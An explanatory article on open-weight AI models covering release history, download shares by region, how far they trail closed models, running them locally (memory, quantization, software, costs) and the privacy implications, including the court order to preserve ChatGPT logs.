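# Open-weight AI models and running AI locally: control, safety, licensing and resilience

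## What an open-weight model is and who releases them

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights anyone can download. The weights, or parameters, are the numbers the model learned in training. Together with the architecture, the fixed plan of calculations that uses them, they determine what the model computes. Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen and the models of the Chinese company DeepSeek are open-weight. Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's main GPT models are closed, meaning that the developer keeps the weights private and customers use the model over the internet.

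A language model works on text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns the tokens into lists of numbers, combines these with the weights through many layers of multiplication and addition, and produces a probability for every possible next token. Software picks one of these tokens, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. Running a model in this way is called inference, and it doesn't change the weights.

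A model's weights are set during training. A program gives the model a stretch of text, checks how much probability the model assigned to the token that actually came next, and adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the error. Developers repeat this over trillions of tokens on thousands of specialized chips. Fine-tuning trains the finished model further on a much smaller set of examples, which can take a few hours on one machine for a small model. The initial training is the expensive step, but it happens only once, and the resulting weights can be stored in a set of files.

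Someone who uses a hosted model, meaning one that runs on another party's servers, sends text and gets text back. The provider chooses the version, the filters, the price and how long the service lasts. Someone who downloads the weights holds the model itself and can run it without a connection, keep an old version, fine-tune it or study the calculations inside it. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, point out that some interpretability research, which tries to work out what happens inside a model, needs this direct access and cannot be done through a provider's interface. (The framework is the joint work of Concordia AI, a safety organization, and Z.AI, which itself publishes the open-weight GLM models.)

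The download leaves out the provider's surrounding system of search tools, filters and monitoring, and usually the training data too. People do not have to run an open-weight model at home, because many companies host such models and sell access to them. A customer of one of these companies is in much the same position as a customer of OpenAI, except that they can take the same model elsewhere.

### Degrees of openness

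Developers can choose how much of a model to release. They can keep it in the laboratory, offer it only as a hosted service, or stage the release by putting out smaller or weaker versions first and watching how people use them. They can also give the weights only to applicants they approve, or post them for everybody. The fullest release adds the training data and code, so that others can study how the model was made and try to rebuild it. Irene Solaiman argued in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) that release is a gradient of this kind rather than a choice between open and closed. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, a lecture at Harvard, gives the chipmaker Nvidia's Nemotron models as the prime example of an intermediate case, because Nvidia publishes a good amount of the data behind them but not all of it.

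News reports and companies often call any downloadable model "open source". In software, that term has a settled meaning, because source code is the form in which programmers write and change a program. Weights fit that meaning poorly. Developers can alter them by fine-tuning, but nobody can tell from them which texts the original developer chose, what it filtered out or how it ran the training. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition for software, now has one for AI as well. It requires the weights, the code, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a comparable system. The initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* objects to releasing weights alone on practical grounds, because the original developer's decisions become defaults for everyone who builds on the model.

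Very few well-known models meet the definition. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) checked sixteen notable open releases and found none that came with the information about training data that the definition requires. The models that do come with data and code are mostly research projects, such as Pythia from EleutherAI, Olmo from the Allen Institute for AI, and a national model that a Swiss public consortium trained on public supercomputers. Licensing also disqualifies several popular open-weight models, because their terms include conditions that no open-source license may contain.

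A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot later close the model, although it can open a closed model at any time. This separates published weights from every more restricted form of access, and Tse and colleagues call such releases "one-directional". If the developer deletes the files from its own page, copies that others have made still work. The developer also cannot see who runs those copies or for what, and a correction reaches only users who choose to install it. By contrast, the provider of a hosted model can change the filters for everyone overnight.

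Much of the argument over open weights comes back to the fact that a release cannot be undone. A company that was too cautious in holding a model back loses some time but can still publish it, whereas a company that was wrong to publish cannot recall the model. This is a reason for care before release. How strong a reason depends on how much harm the model would add to what people can already do, and on how much the delay would hurt those who would have used it well. For many users, permanence is also the main attraction, because the developer cannot take the model away from them.

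### From GPT-2 to Kimi K3

In February 2019, OpenAI drew public attention to the question of whether to release a model's weights when it described a language model named GPT-2 and declined to publish the full version. The model had 1.5 billion parameters, which is small by present standards. OpenAI worried that people would use it to produce deceptive text in bulk, so it released a small version first, larger ones in May and August, and the full model in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. OpenAI withheld the weights of its next models and sold hosted access instead.

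In February 2023, Meta offered LLaMA, a family of models with up to 65 billion parameters, only to researchers who applied for access. Within about a week, somebody had posted the weights on a file-sharing network. Meta sent takedown requests, but the copies stayed in circulation, which showed that restricting access does little once enough people have the weights. In July, Meta released Llama 2 openly, on terms that allowed most businesses to use it. The French company Mistral AI published its first model that September, and in July 2024 Meta released a version of Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters.

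The release that most changed opinion of open-weight models was R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek published in January 2025. R1 has 671 billion parameters and writes out long chains of reasoning before it answers. OpenAI had shown the first well-known model of this type, o1-preview, only four months earlier. R1 had a permissive license, and it persuaded many people who had seen open-weight models as inferior substitutes that such models could stay close behind the most capable ones. In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. In July 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which has about 2.8 trillion parameters, nearly two thousand times as many as GPT-2, the model OpenAI had hesitated to release in 2019.

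### Who publishes, and who downloads

Most open-weight models are on Hugging Face, a site where developers post models and data for others to download. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 of the main open language models there from November 2023 to March 2026 and grouped them by where their publishers are headquartered.

| Region | Main publishers and their models | Downloads to March 2026 | Share of the total |
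|---|---|---|---|
| China | Alibaba (Qwen), DeepSeek, Moonshot AI (Kimi), Z.AI, also known as Zhipu (GLM), MiniMax, Xiaomi (MiMo), Tencent, Baidu | 1.15 billion | 56% |
| United States | Meta (Llama), Google (Gemma), Microsoft (Phi), Nvidia (Nemotron), OpenAI (gpt-oss), Allen Institute for AI (Olmo), IBM (Granite) | 723 million | 35% |
| Europe | Mistral AI, Hugging Face (SmolLM) | 163 million | 8% |

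The leading region has changed twice in that time. Mistral's early models gave Europe more than half of all downloads for a while, Llama 3 then did the same for the United States, and China passed the American total in the summer of 2025. Most of China's lead comes from one company's models, Qwen, which had 942 million downloads by March 2026, about twice as many as Llama. Europe has declined the most. Its share of new derivatives, which are modified versions that other people build from a released model, fell from 58% in January 2024 to 4% in February 2026, while China's rose to 70%.

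Download counts are a rough measure of use, as Lambert and Brand acknowledge. Hugging Face counts any request for a model's files as a download, so an automated test that fetches a small model every night adds hundreds of downloads a year, while a bank that copies a large model once and serves it to thousands of employees adds one. This favors small models, and Qwen comes in many small sizes. In February 2026, six small Qwen models, none above 8 billion parameters, were downloaded as many times as all models from six rival publishers combined. When Lambert and Brand compared models only with others of similar size and age, two American models, the larger gpt-oss and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super, did exceptionally well among large models.

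Other counts differ because they include different things. Hugging Face (2026) gives Chinese models 41% of the past year's downloads. It also attributes about half of all downloads on the site to individuals or scattered groups with no clear country, so the 41% presumably excludes those or covers another period. Fortune (2026) reported in August that Alibaba's models had passed 3 billion downloads in six months, against 418 million for Google and 227 million for Meta so far that year. That is three times what Lambert and Brand counted for Qwen over more than two years. Growth may explain part of the difference, but Lambert and Brand also counted only mainline language models and filtered suspicious spikes out of the older data. The ranking is the same in all of these counts, but the exact shares are not very reliable.

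Chinese models also lead open-weight use by measures other than downloads. Lambert and Brand estimate that the Chinese share of open-model use on OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to the hosted models they choose, rose from under 3% to over 70% in 14 months. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) examined research papers that relied on a single model family. Among those that used an open-weight family, 60.5% used a Chinese one, and about half used Qwen. Gpt-oss appeared in 0.7% of the single-family papers.

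Few American publishers released models at the largest sizes for most of 2026. *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026), from the Chinese financial site 华尔街见闻, summarized a Hugging Face study of the year's first seven months. The biggest original American release had fewer than 130 billion parameters in five of those months, while the biggest Chinese release had at least 754 billion in every month. Most American releases above 100 billion parameters were Chinese models that had been fine-tuned, compressed or converted for particular chips. The main original American models of that size were Nvidia's Nemotron 3 series, Arcee AI's Trinity-Large and the start-up Thinking Machines Lab's Inkling, which was the largest at 952 billion parameters.

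That has begun to shift. Meta now offers an open version of its newer Muse models, and on December 1, 2026 Amazon published the weights of Ergo, which became the strongest American open-weight model. But Chinese models still hold most of the places among the most popular open models on Hugging Face, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI* (2026), a Chinese news portal's article about the site's study of autumn 2026.

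### How far behind the closed models

A difference of 30 points on a test of ability means little to anyone who does not know the test, so analysts convert the difference into time. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures an open model's lag as the time between the first day a publicly available closed model scored at least as high and the day the open model's weights became public. The scores come from the Progress Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models. Scores on the company's better-known Intelligence Index are hard to compare across years because its tests change from version to version.

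The best open-weight model in early December 2026 was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 337 points against 368 for the leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2. Another Claude model had reached Kimi's level 64 days before Moonshot published the weights on November 4. By December 3 the lag had grown to 93 days, or about three months, because no better open model had come out in the 29 days since. Ergo, with 323 points, was 177 days behind, or about six months. Earlier landmark open-weight models had lags in the same range at release, with 71 days for the largest Llama 3.1, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 and 95 for Kimi K3.

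The lag therefore grows by a day every day and drops when someone releases a stronger open model. Measuring it just after a big release makes open models look closer than they usually are, and an average over a longer period varies less. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many tests into one Capabilities Index, found an average lag of four months since January 2026. An earlier Epoch AI estimate was three months. Mozilla, which campaigns for open models, estimated about 4.4 months from data on the length of tasks that a model completes half the time, measured by how long they take a human.

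The estimated lag depends more on the choice of tests than on the arithmetic. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks, some with public questions and some with private ones. Open models trailed closed ones by roughly four to six months on the public benchmarks and by eight to ten months on the private ones. A plausible reason is that public questions end up in training data, or that developers tune their models toward widely quoted tests. Closed developers can do this too, so the finding implies that open models gain more from it. If that still holds, an index built largely on familiar tests understates the lag for users with unfamiliar problems.

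Sources also disagree on the trend. The same study found that the gap was smallest around the release of R1 in January 2025. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, a mid-2026 chart based on the Intelligence Index, the gap was widest, at nearly ten months, with the release of DeepSeek's previous model in December 2024. It then narrowed to between two and three and a half months. Since the two DeepSeek models came out only a month apart, some of the disagreement may come from where each series starts.

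Dborin (2026), in *Prediction*, showed how misleading such a trend can be. He fitted a straight line to the lag on the Intelligence Index and found that it would reach zero on December 3, 2026. He did not believe this result, so he repeated the analysis on 18 benchmarks and found that the average lag had stayed flat throughout, at just under five months. Raschka measured a lag of 93 days on December 3.

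Once the best models all score close to the maximum on an old benchmark, it also stops showing whether some are more capable than others. To deal with this, the research firm SemiAnalysis divides the history into eras and judges each era's models by the benchmarks that mattered at the time.

Judging by the published indexes, the best open model is probably three to five months behind the best closed model on sale, and hidden tests suggest that the gap may be larger. The gap also varies by task. 凤凰网 reported that Z.AI's GLM-5.2 beat Claude Fable 5 in one test of web page design at less than a tenth of the list price, but in some fields, including cybersecurity, open models may lag further behind than they do overall. All these figures compare open models with closed models that the public can use. Raschka notes that the laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased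 models, in which case open models are further behind the laboratories' best internal work, by an amount that outsiders cannot measure.

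## How a model runs on your own hardware

Running a model locally takes four steps: downloading the weights, loading them into memory, processing the prompt and generating the answer one token at a time. Only the download needs an internet connection.

Downloading a model is an ordinary file transfer. A compressed model with 8 billion parameters usually comes as a single file of 4 or 5 GB. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* comes as 96 files, most of them about 17 GB each.

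Next, a program copies the weights from the disk into memory that the processor can read quickly. On a PC with a graphics card, the best place is the card's own memory, which is fast but small. Recent Macs have one larger pool of memory that the main processor and the graphics chip share. If the weights don't fit, the program can leave some of them in the computer's ordinary memory or on the disk, but the model then runs much more slowly.

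The model then processes the prompt. The program already has all of the prompt's tokens, so it can run them through the model together and use each weight it fetches from memory for hundreds or thousands of tokens. The chip's multiplication speed limits this stage. A user who pastes in a long document may wait a while before the first word of the answer appears.

Generation works differently, because each new token depends on the one before it. The chip has to fetch the weights again for every token, and it does so little arithmetic with each weight that it spends most of its time waiting for the next weight to arrive. Speed therefore depends mainly on memory bandwidth, the amount of data the chip can read from memory per second.

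### Memory and speed

The memory that the weights need follows a simple rule:

memory in bytes = number of parameters × bits per weight ÷ 8

A model with 8 billion parameters needs 16 GB at 16 bits per weight, the usual precision after training, and 4 GB at 4 bits. The 16-bit file of Llama 3.1 8B used in *Which Quantization Should I Use?* (Kurt, 2026) was 16.1 GB. Files at 4 bits are usually a little larger than the number of parameters times the bits per weight, because they also hold scaling factors. Epoch AI allows 0.54 bytes per parameter for 4-bit files instead of 0.5.

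A conversation also takes up memory, because the model stores intermediate results for every token so far and uses them to compute later ones. This store, called the key-value cache, grows in proportion to the length of the text. Its size per token is 2 × layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × bytes per number. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers and 8 key-value heads with 128 numbers each, so at 16 bits its cache takes about 131 KB per token. That is about 1 GB for a conversation of 8,000 tokens and 17 GB for the longest text the model can handle, four times the size of its 4-bit weights.

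Other designs need more memory. Epoch AI assumed 6.6 GiB for 8,000 tokens and about 15 GiB for 20,000, plus 2 GiB for the software. (A GiB is about 7% more than a GB.) Reasoning models can reach 20,000 tokens in one answer. On those assumptions, a gaming card with 32 GB of memory can hold a 4-bit model of about 40 billion parameters with 8,000 tokens, but only about 25 billion with 20,000.

The ceiling on generation speed is another division:

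tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token

A laptop with a memory bandwidth of 100 GB/s can read a 4 GB model at most 25 times a second. Because it reads the whole model for each token, it produces at most 25 tokens a second. *Intelligence per Watt* (Saad-Falcon, Narayan et al., 2025) lists bandwidths of 60 GB/s for an iPhone 16 Pro, 546 GB/s for Apple's M4 Max chip and up to 8,000 GB/s for data-center chips. The same model could run at no more than 15, 136 and 2,000 tokens a second on these, respectively. Real speeds are lower, partly because the chip must also read the key-value cache.

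The calculation so far assumes a dense model, which uses every weight to compute every token. A mixture-of-experts model divides most of its weights into blocks called experts. In each layer, a small router scores the experts for the current token and sends it through the few with the highest scores. The router may choose different experts for the next token, so all of them should be in memory, but the chip reads only the chosen ones. The total number of parameters therefore determines how much memory the model needs, while the number of active parameters, those used for one token, determines its speed.

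| Model at 4 bits per weight | Memory for weights | Read per token | Ceiling at 100 GB/s | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters, dense | 4 GB | 4 GB | 25 tokens/s | Ordinary laptop |
| 30 billion parameters, 3 billion active | 15 GB | 1.5 GB | 67 tokens/s | Laptop or desktop with at least 24 GB |
| Kimi K3, 2.8 trillion parameters, 104 billion active | 1,400 GB | 52 GB | 2 tokens/s, if it fitted | Data-center servers |

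The 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model needs nearly four times as much memory as the 8-billion one but can run more than twice as fast. A dense 30-billion-parameter model would generate fewer than seven tokens a second on that laptop. Mixture-of-experts models therefore suit computers that have plenty of fairly slow memory.

Kimi K3 takes the same design much further. It uses 16 of its 896 experts for each token and has 104 billion active parameters, according to Nvidia. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, puts the download at 1.56 TB, which is more than the 1.4 TB in the table because Moonshot kept some of the weights at 16 bits. According to a user's post on Moonshot AI's Hugging Face page, the model needs at least eight of Nvidia's B300 chips, with 288 GB of memory each, or sixteen B200s. A home computer could in principle read the experts from its disk as needed, but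 a fast solid-state drive delivers about 7 GB a second, so each token would take around seven seconds and a 1,000-token answer about two hours.

In practice, most people who want to use Kimi K3 have to rely on somebody else's servers. Moonshot itself ran short of servers and stopped accepting new subscribers three days after unveiling the model. Krywko (2026), in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, reports an analyst's view that publishing the weights let Moonshot use chips that other companies had already bought.

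Speculative decoding can exceed the speed ceiling. A small draft model guesses the next several tokens, and the large model checks all of them in one pass, as it would process a prompt. Each correct guess saves a separate pass, so the gain is smaller when the draft model guesses badly. The post on Moonshot AI's page cites tests in which this raised Kimi K3's speed from 118 to 370 tokens a second per user.

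### Quantization

Quantization makes most models small enough to run on home computers. It replaces each weight with a small whole number and stores a scale for converting that number back. Kurt describes the simplest 4-bit format in llama.cpp, a popular program for running models locally. The format divides the weights into blocks of 32 and stores each block as one scale and 32 whole numbers between −8 and 7. If the scale is 0.01, a weight of 0.0337 is stored as 3, which the program later reads as 0.03. Each scale takes up 16 bits, so the format uses an average of 4.5 bits per weight.

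The rounding error depends on the step between neighboring values. If the largest weight in a block has size *a* and the format has *b* bits, the step is about 2*a* ÷ (2^*b* − 1), and the variance of the rounding error is about the step squared divided by 12. Removing one bit roughly doubles the step and quadruples the variance. One unusually large weight widens the step for its whole block, so small blocks preserve more quality than large ones. Newer llama.cpp formats arrange blocks in groups of 256 weights and use extra bits for the scales. Other methods, such as GPTQ and AWQ, run sample text through the model to find which rounding errors would do the most damage.

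Lian, Krichene and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization Inflates Reasoning*, compared several quantization methods on tests of mathematics, science, coding and general reasoning. *The Geometry of LLM Quantization* (2025) gives perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts real text, for widths down to about 2 bits. The ranges below for the two Qwen models run from the worst method to the best. The Llama column gives the GPTQ result first, then the result for another method, HPTQ.

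| Bits per weight | Qwen3-4B, average reasoning score | Qwen3-30B, average reasoning score | Llama-3.2-3B, perplexity (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 72.5 | 74.8 | 11.0 |
| About 4 | 61.2 to 73.2 | 74.1 to 77.3 | 12.0 to 11.3 |
| About 3 | 45.7 to 67.1 | 64.4 to 74.7 | 15.2 to 12.5 |
| About 2 | not tested | not tested | 358 to 22.6 |

With a good method, a 4-bit model performs almost as well as the original. The 4-bit scores above the original are presumably noise, since Lian and colleagues used at most 100 questions per test. At 3 bits the choice of method makes a large difference, and small models degrade more than large ones. At 2 bits the smallest model in the table loses much of its ability to predict text, even with the better method. *Extreme Low-Bit Inference in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that 2-bit models also reason differently, either failing to find a path to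 a solution or failing to commit to an answer.

The loss also depends on the task. Kurt's 3-bit versions of Llama 3.1 8B averaged between 65.5 and 68.8 on five tests, against 69.5 for the original. The smallest version lost more than nine points on school mathematics but less than one on choosing sensible endings to everyday stories. An early error in a calculation spoils every later step, whereas a multiple-choice question about common sense needs only one good judgment.

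Studies differ on how much accuracy a model loses at 4 bits. *Intelligence per Watt* measured a loss of about 2.5 points from 16 bits to 8, and about as much again from 8 to 4. *Quantization Hurts Reasoning?* (2025) found no loss from 4-bit weights, or from using 8 bits for both the weights and the intermediate results. The two studies used different models and number formats. Still, on one graduate-level test in *Intelligence per Watt*, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model at 4 bits scored 49.0%, just above the 48.5% of a 4-billion-parameter one at 16 bits, and by the memory rule the larger model needs slightly less space. Someone with a fixed amount of memory usually does better with a larger model at 4 bits than with a smaller one at full precision.

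Quantized reasoning models may also write more before they answer. In the tests by Lian and colleagues, 4-bit versions of Qwen3-4B used 5% to 43% more reasoning tokens on average, depending on the method, and two 3-bit versions used almost four times as many as the original. The extra tokens can cancel the gain in speed. On one set of problems, the 4-bit model took 292 seconds and the 16-bit model took 285. *Quantization Hurts Reasoning?* had found no such increase in length. *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (2026) helps explain the difference, because it found answers of nearly normal length at 4 bits and much longer ones at 3 bits. In that study, one 3-bit method cut accuracy on a mathematics test from 85.6% to 47.0% and made the reasoning 4.5 times as long.

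Developers can avoid much of the damage by rounding the weights during training, so that the model learns to work with coarse values. Moonshot did this with Kimi K3. Its published files already hold most weights at 4 bits, so converting them to another 4-bit format makes them almost no smaller.

### The software

Most people who run models on their own computers use llama.cpp, either directly or inside another program. It is a free program written in C and C++ that runs on ordinary processors as well as graphics cards. Its file format, GGUF, packs the weights and the settings needed to run them into one file. The program can map this file into memory, so the operating system loads parts of it as the program needs them.

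Ollama makes this easier for beginners. It started as a wrapper around llama.cpp and offers a catalogue of models that users can download and start with a short command. But it also sells access to hosted models, which are easy to confuse with the ones that run locally. iGeeksBlog's *Kimi K3's open weights are here* noted at the model's release that Ollama offered Kimi K3 only through the cloud. A user who picks such a model in Ollama sends text to a server, even though the program is on their own machine.

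vLLM is meant for organizations that serve many people from powerful graphics cards. It computes answers to many requests together, so that each weight the chip reads serves several users. It also accepts requests in the same format as OpenAI's hosted service, so a company can often switch an existing application to its own server by changing an address and a model name. Saad-Falcon and colleagues found that efficiency on an M4 Max differed by only 3% to 12% between vLLM, llama.cpp and a similar program called SGLang. A single user can reasonably choose whichever is easiest to install.

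### How good are the models that fit at home?

In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated how long it takes for a model that fits on one gaming card to match the best model in the world. The card was Nvidia's RTX 5090, which then cost under $2,500, or its predecessor for earlier models. Epoch AI fitted one trend line to the best models that would fit on the card at 4 bits and another to the best models of any size, then measured the gap between the lines in months. The average lag was 6.3 months on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a little over seven months on two tests of knowledge and reasoning, and 12.4 months on LM Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers.

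The true lag is probably longer. Epoch AI warns that developers are more likely to tune small models for particular benchmarks, and the gap was widest on the human votes, which are harder to prepare for than a fixed list of questions. Epoch AI also took its scores from published evaluations and did not test 4-bit copies on the card, so the measured lag excludes any loss from quantization. However, it left out models that run partly from ordinary memory. Including them might shorten the lag, because mixture-of-experts models can run this way at a tolerable speed.

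Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of the group's findings, had no newer estimate for consumer hardware in late November 2026. The lag for a home computer can't be shorter than the lag for open-weight models of any size, which Epoch AI put at four months in May. Six to twelve months remains a reasonable guess for short questions, but it is based on models that are more than a year old.

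Saad-Falcon and colleagues measured what share of people's requests a local model could handle. They gave about a million requests to more than 20 models, each with at most 20 billion active parameters. Half of the requests were real ChatGPT prompts, and nearly all the rest were reasoning problems. A problem with a known solution counted as handled if the local model got it right. A chat request counted if the local model's answer beat or tied the answer from Qwen3-235B, a much larger open model that also served as the judge.

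The study's best-known figure is that local models can handle 88.7% of these requests, but that assumes someone picks the best of the 20-odd models for each request with hindsight. The best single model, gpt-oss-120B, handled 71.4%. Its weights take up about 60 GB at 4 bits, which is more memory than most laptops have. Among models that fit more easily, Qwen3-14B handled 60.0%, Qwen3-8B 57.5% and Qwen3-4B 49.6%. Local models did much better on chat than on reasoning. gpt-oss-120B handled about 89% of the ChatGPT prompts and 65% of the main set of reasoning problems. Local models solved only about 5% of the hardest reasoning problems.

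The best local model of 2023 handled 23.2% of the requests, and the best of 2025 handled 71.3%. Accuracy divided by power consumption, the measure the paper is named after, rose 5.3-fold over the same period. Better models accounted for a factor of 3.1 and better chips for a factor of 1.7. Data-center chips were still more efficient than local ones, even when they handled one request at a time. Nvidia's B200 was 1.4 times as efficient per watt as the M4 Max, and because it also finished sooner, it was 1.6 to 2.3 times as efficient per unit of energy.

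### Longer tasks

These results mostly concern single answers. An agent repeatedly calls a tool, reads the result and decides what to do next, sometimes for dozens of steps. In a smaller experiment, Saad-Falcon and colleagues gave agents 80 command-line tasks and 165 research and assistance tasks. On a Mac with 128 GB of memory, gpt-oss-120B completed 28.2% of the command-line tasks. Qwen3-30B, which would fit on a gaming card at 4 bits, completed 6.4% of the assistance tasks.

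On a server with eight data-center chips, the same models scored about two points higher, which is within the margin of error, but finished ten or eleven times as fast. So the weak results come from the models and the difficulty of the tasks, and better hardware mainly saves time. Model size doesn't fully explain the results either, since Qwen3-235B did no better on the assistance tasks than the 30-billion-parameter model in the same family. The experiment included no closed models, so it doesn't measure how far behind them the local ones are.

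Quantization can make an agent less reliable with little change in its benchmark score. *Flat Score, Amplified Failures* (2026) compared agents at 16 and 4 bits and found that the share of tool calls naming a tool the agent didn't have rose from 19.5% to 38.3%. Models that rarely invented tools at 16 bits didn't start doing so at 4. Overall success stayed almost the same because the benchmark allowed ten failed calls per task and the agents usually recovered. Agents wouldn't have that allowance in a setting where a wrong call costs money or can't be undone.

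Other studies of agents suggest something similar, though less clearly. *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* (2026) cites earlier work in which 4-bit versions lost 1% to 3% on planning and tool use but 10% to 15% on realistic applications. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) found that coding agents could keep their accuracy at 4 bits while failing in different ways. Every model in that study, quantized or not, scored zero on the hardest problems. In *Quantization Effects on Tool-Failure Recovery Vary Across Prompts and Evaluation Designs* (2026), neither 8-bit nor 4-bit agents were consistently better at recovering when a tool broke. *Quantization Thresholds Replicate, Failure Modes Do Not* (2026) tested three models in Polish and recommends never running them below 3 bits for agentic work.

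For now, someone choosing a local model for an agent should test it on their own tasks and count failed steps as well as final successes. A good score on short questions is weak evidence of how well the model will work as an agent.

### What it costs

Hosted services charge per token, whereas local running costs a lot at the start and then only electricity. The number of tokens at which the two come out equal is:

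break-even, in millions of tokens = hardware price ÷ (hosted price − electricity cost, both per million tokens)

The electricity cost per million tokens is the power in watts times the price per kilowatt-hour, divided by both 3.6 and the number of tokens per second.

For example, a $2,500 gaming card running Qwen3-32B at 4 bits can generate about 100 tokens a second for one user, a limit set by the card's bandwidth. This example assumes that the card draws 500 watts and that electricity costs 15 cents per kilowatt-hour. Hosted access to the same model cost $0.45 per million output tokens in August 2025, according to prices that Saad-Falcon and colleagues collected from OpenRouter.

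| Use of the card | Tokens per second | Electricity per million tokens | Break-even | Time to reach it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One user, day and night | 100 | $0.21 | 10.3 billion tokens | 3.3 years |
| One user, two hours a day | 100 | $0.21 | 10.3 billion tokens | 39 years |
| Many users at once, day and night | 1,000 | $0.02 | 5.8 billion tokens | 67 days |

Most of the difference comes from idle hardware. A person who chats for two hours a day leaves the card unused for the other twenty-two, while a hosting company keeps its chips busier by sharing them among customers around the world. The company also gains efficiency by processing requests together. Saad-Falcon and colleagues found that a B200 chip was 11 to 20 times as energy-efficient when handling 64 requests at a time as when handling one. An office that keeps its own server busy can get some of these benefits, but a single user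 mostly can't.

The table leaves out input tokens, for which hosts charge $0.10 per million with this model. Agents resend the growing conversation at every step, so input can make up most of the bill, while a local machine can often keep the earlier part in its cache. Including input charges and caching shortens the payback period for heavy users of agents, but including the rest of the computer, repairs and the owner's time lengthens it.

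Falling prices lengthen the payback period further. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that the price of a given level of performance falls by a factor of five to ten each year. If the hosted price of $0.45 fell fivefold, it would be 9 cents, less than the single user's electricity cost, and the card would never pay for itself by this measure. The comparison somewhat overstates the owner's disadvantage, because the owner could also move to newer, more efficient models.

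The result changes if the local model replaces an expensive closed one. Compared with a service that charges $10 per million output tokens, the same card would break even after about 255 million tokens, or a month of continuous use. This comparison is fair only for work that the local model does well enough. The result also changes for people who already own a suitable computer. A laptop that draws 40 watts and produces 20 tokens a second uses about 8 cents of electricity per million tokens, against 14 cents for hosted output from Qwen3-8B. The saving is only about 6 cents per million tokens, and these users usually have other reasons for running a model locally, such as privacy.

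Some users may do best by running easy requests on their own machine and sending hard ones to a large hosted model. Saad-Falcon and colleagues simulated this for 80 million requests. With a program that sent 80% of requests to the right model, energy use fell by 64% and cost by 59%, compared with sending everything to Qwen3-235B. They used hosted prices for the small models too, so the 59% leaves out the price of the user's own hardware.

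## What local running protects, and what it leaves exposed

Encryption protects a prompt on its way to a server, but the server has to decrypt it before the model can process it, so whoever controls the server can normally read the prompt and keep a copy. Running the model locally improves privacy by giving the user control of the computer, but it doesn't change what other programs on that computer do with the text.

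Suppose a lawyer wants a model to summarize a client's confidential file. Who can get hold of the file depends on which of four arrangements the lawyer uses.

| Arrangement | Who can read the file | Where copies may remain | Whom a court can order to produce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed model, hosted by its developer | The developer's staff and contractors, within its policies | The developer's logs | The developer or the law firm |
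| Open-weight model, hosted by another company | The host, and any service that passes requests to it | The logs of each of these companies | Any of these companies or the law firm |
| Open-weight model on the firm's own server | The firm's administrators | The firm's logs and backups | The law firm |
| Open-weight model on an offline laptop | Anyone who can unlock the laptop | Saved chats on its disk | The lawyer or the law firm |

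DeepSeek publishes its weights, but its own app still sends users' data to DeepSeek, as in the first row of the table. A firm that runs the weights on its own server or through an American host sends no data to DeepSeek.

### The order to keep ChatGPT logs

A copyright case showed that a court can make a provider keep text that its users have deleted. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in late 2023, and other publishers joined later. OpenAI normally erases deleted chats within 30 days, and the publishers suspected that those chats held evidence of infringement. On May 13, 2025, the magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to keep all output logs that it would otherwise delete, even where a user had asked for the deletion or a privacy law required it (Wang, 2025, *In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litig*).

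According to OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025), the order covered the Free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT and most API customers. It excluded the Enterprise and Edu versions, and it did not affect business customers with a "zero data retention" agreement because OpenAI never stored their prompts. A lawyer with a Plus subscription who deleted a client's file that June would have seen it disappear from the account while OpenAI kept a copy.

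OpenAI's duty to keep new chats ended on September 26, 2025, under an agreement with the news publishers. According to MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025), OpenAI still had to keep the data it had already preserved, except data from the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the UK. It also had to keep preserving the output of certain accounts that the two sides had agreed on. In October, OpenAI wrote that only a small, audited legal and security team could open the stored data, and that it had not given the data to the publishers.

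The publishers did get other chats. They first asked for 120 million logs, and OpenAI offered 20 million with personal details removed. OpenAI later proposed to search that sample itself and hand over only the conversations involving the publishers' works. Wang ordered it to produce the whole sample, and a district judge upheld her decision on January 5, 2026. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) explains that the judge found that chats unrelated to the publishers' articles could still bear on OpenAI's fair use defense, and that no rule required the least intrusive method. He also noted that users had given OpenAI their text voluntarily.

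These 20 million chats dated from December 2022 to November 2024, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025). They therefore predate the preservation order, and OpenAI had kept them as part of its normal business. It held tens of billions of logs, so any one chat had about a 0.1% chance or less of being in the sample. But removing names from a legal file may do little to protect the client, because a detailed account of the dispute can still reveal who the client is.

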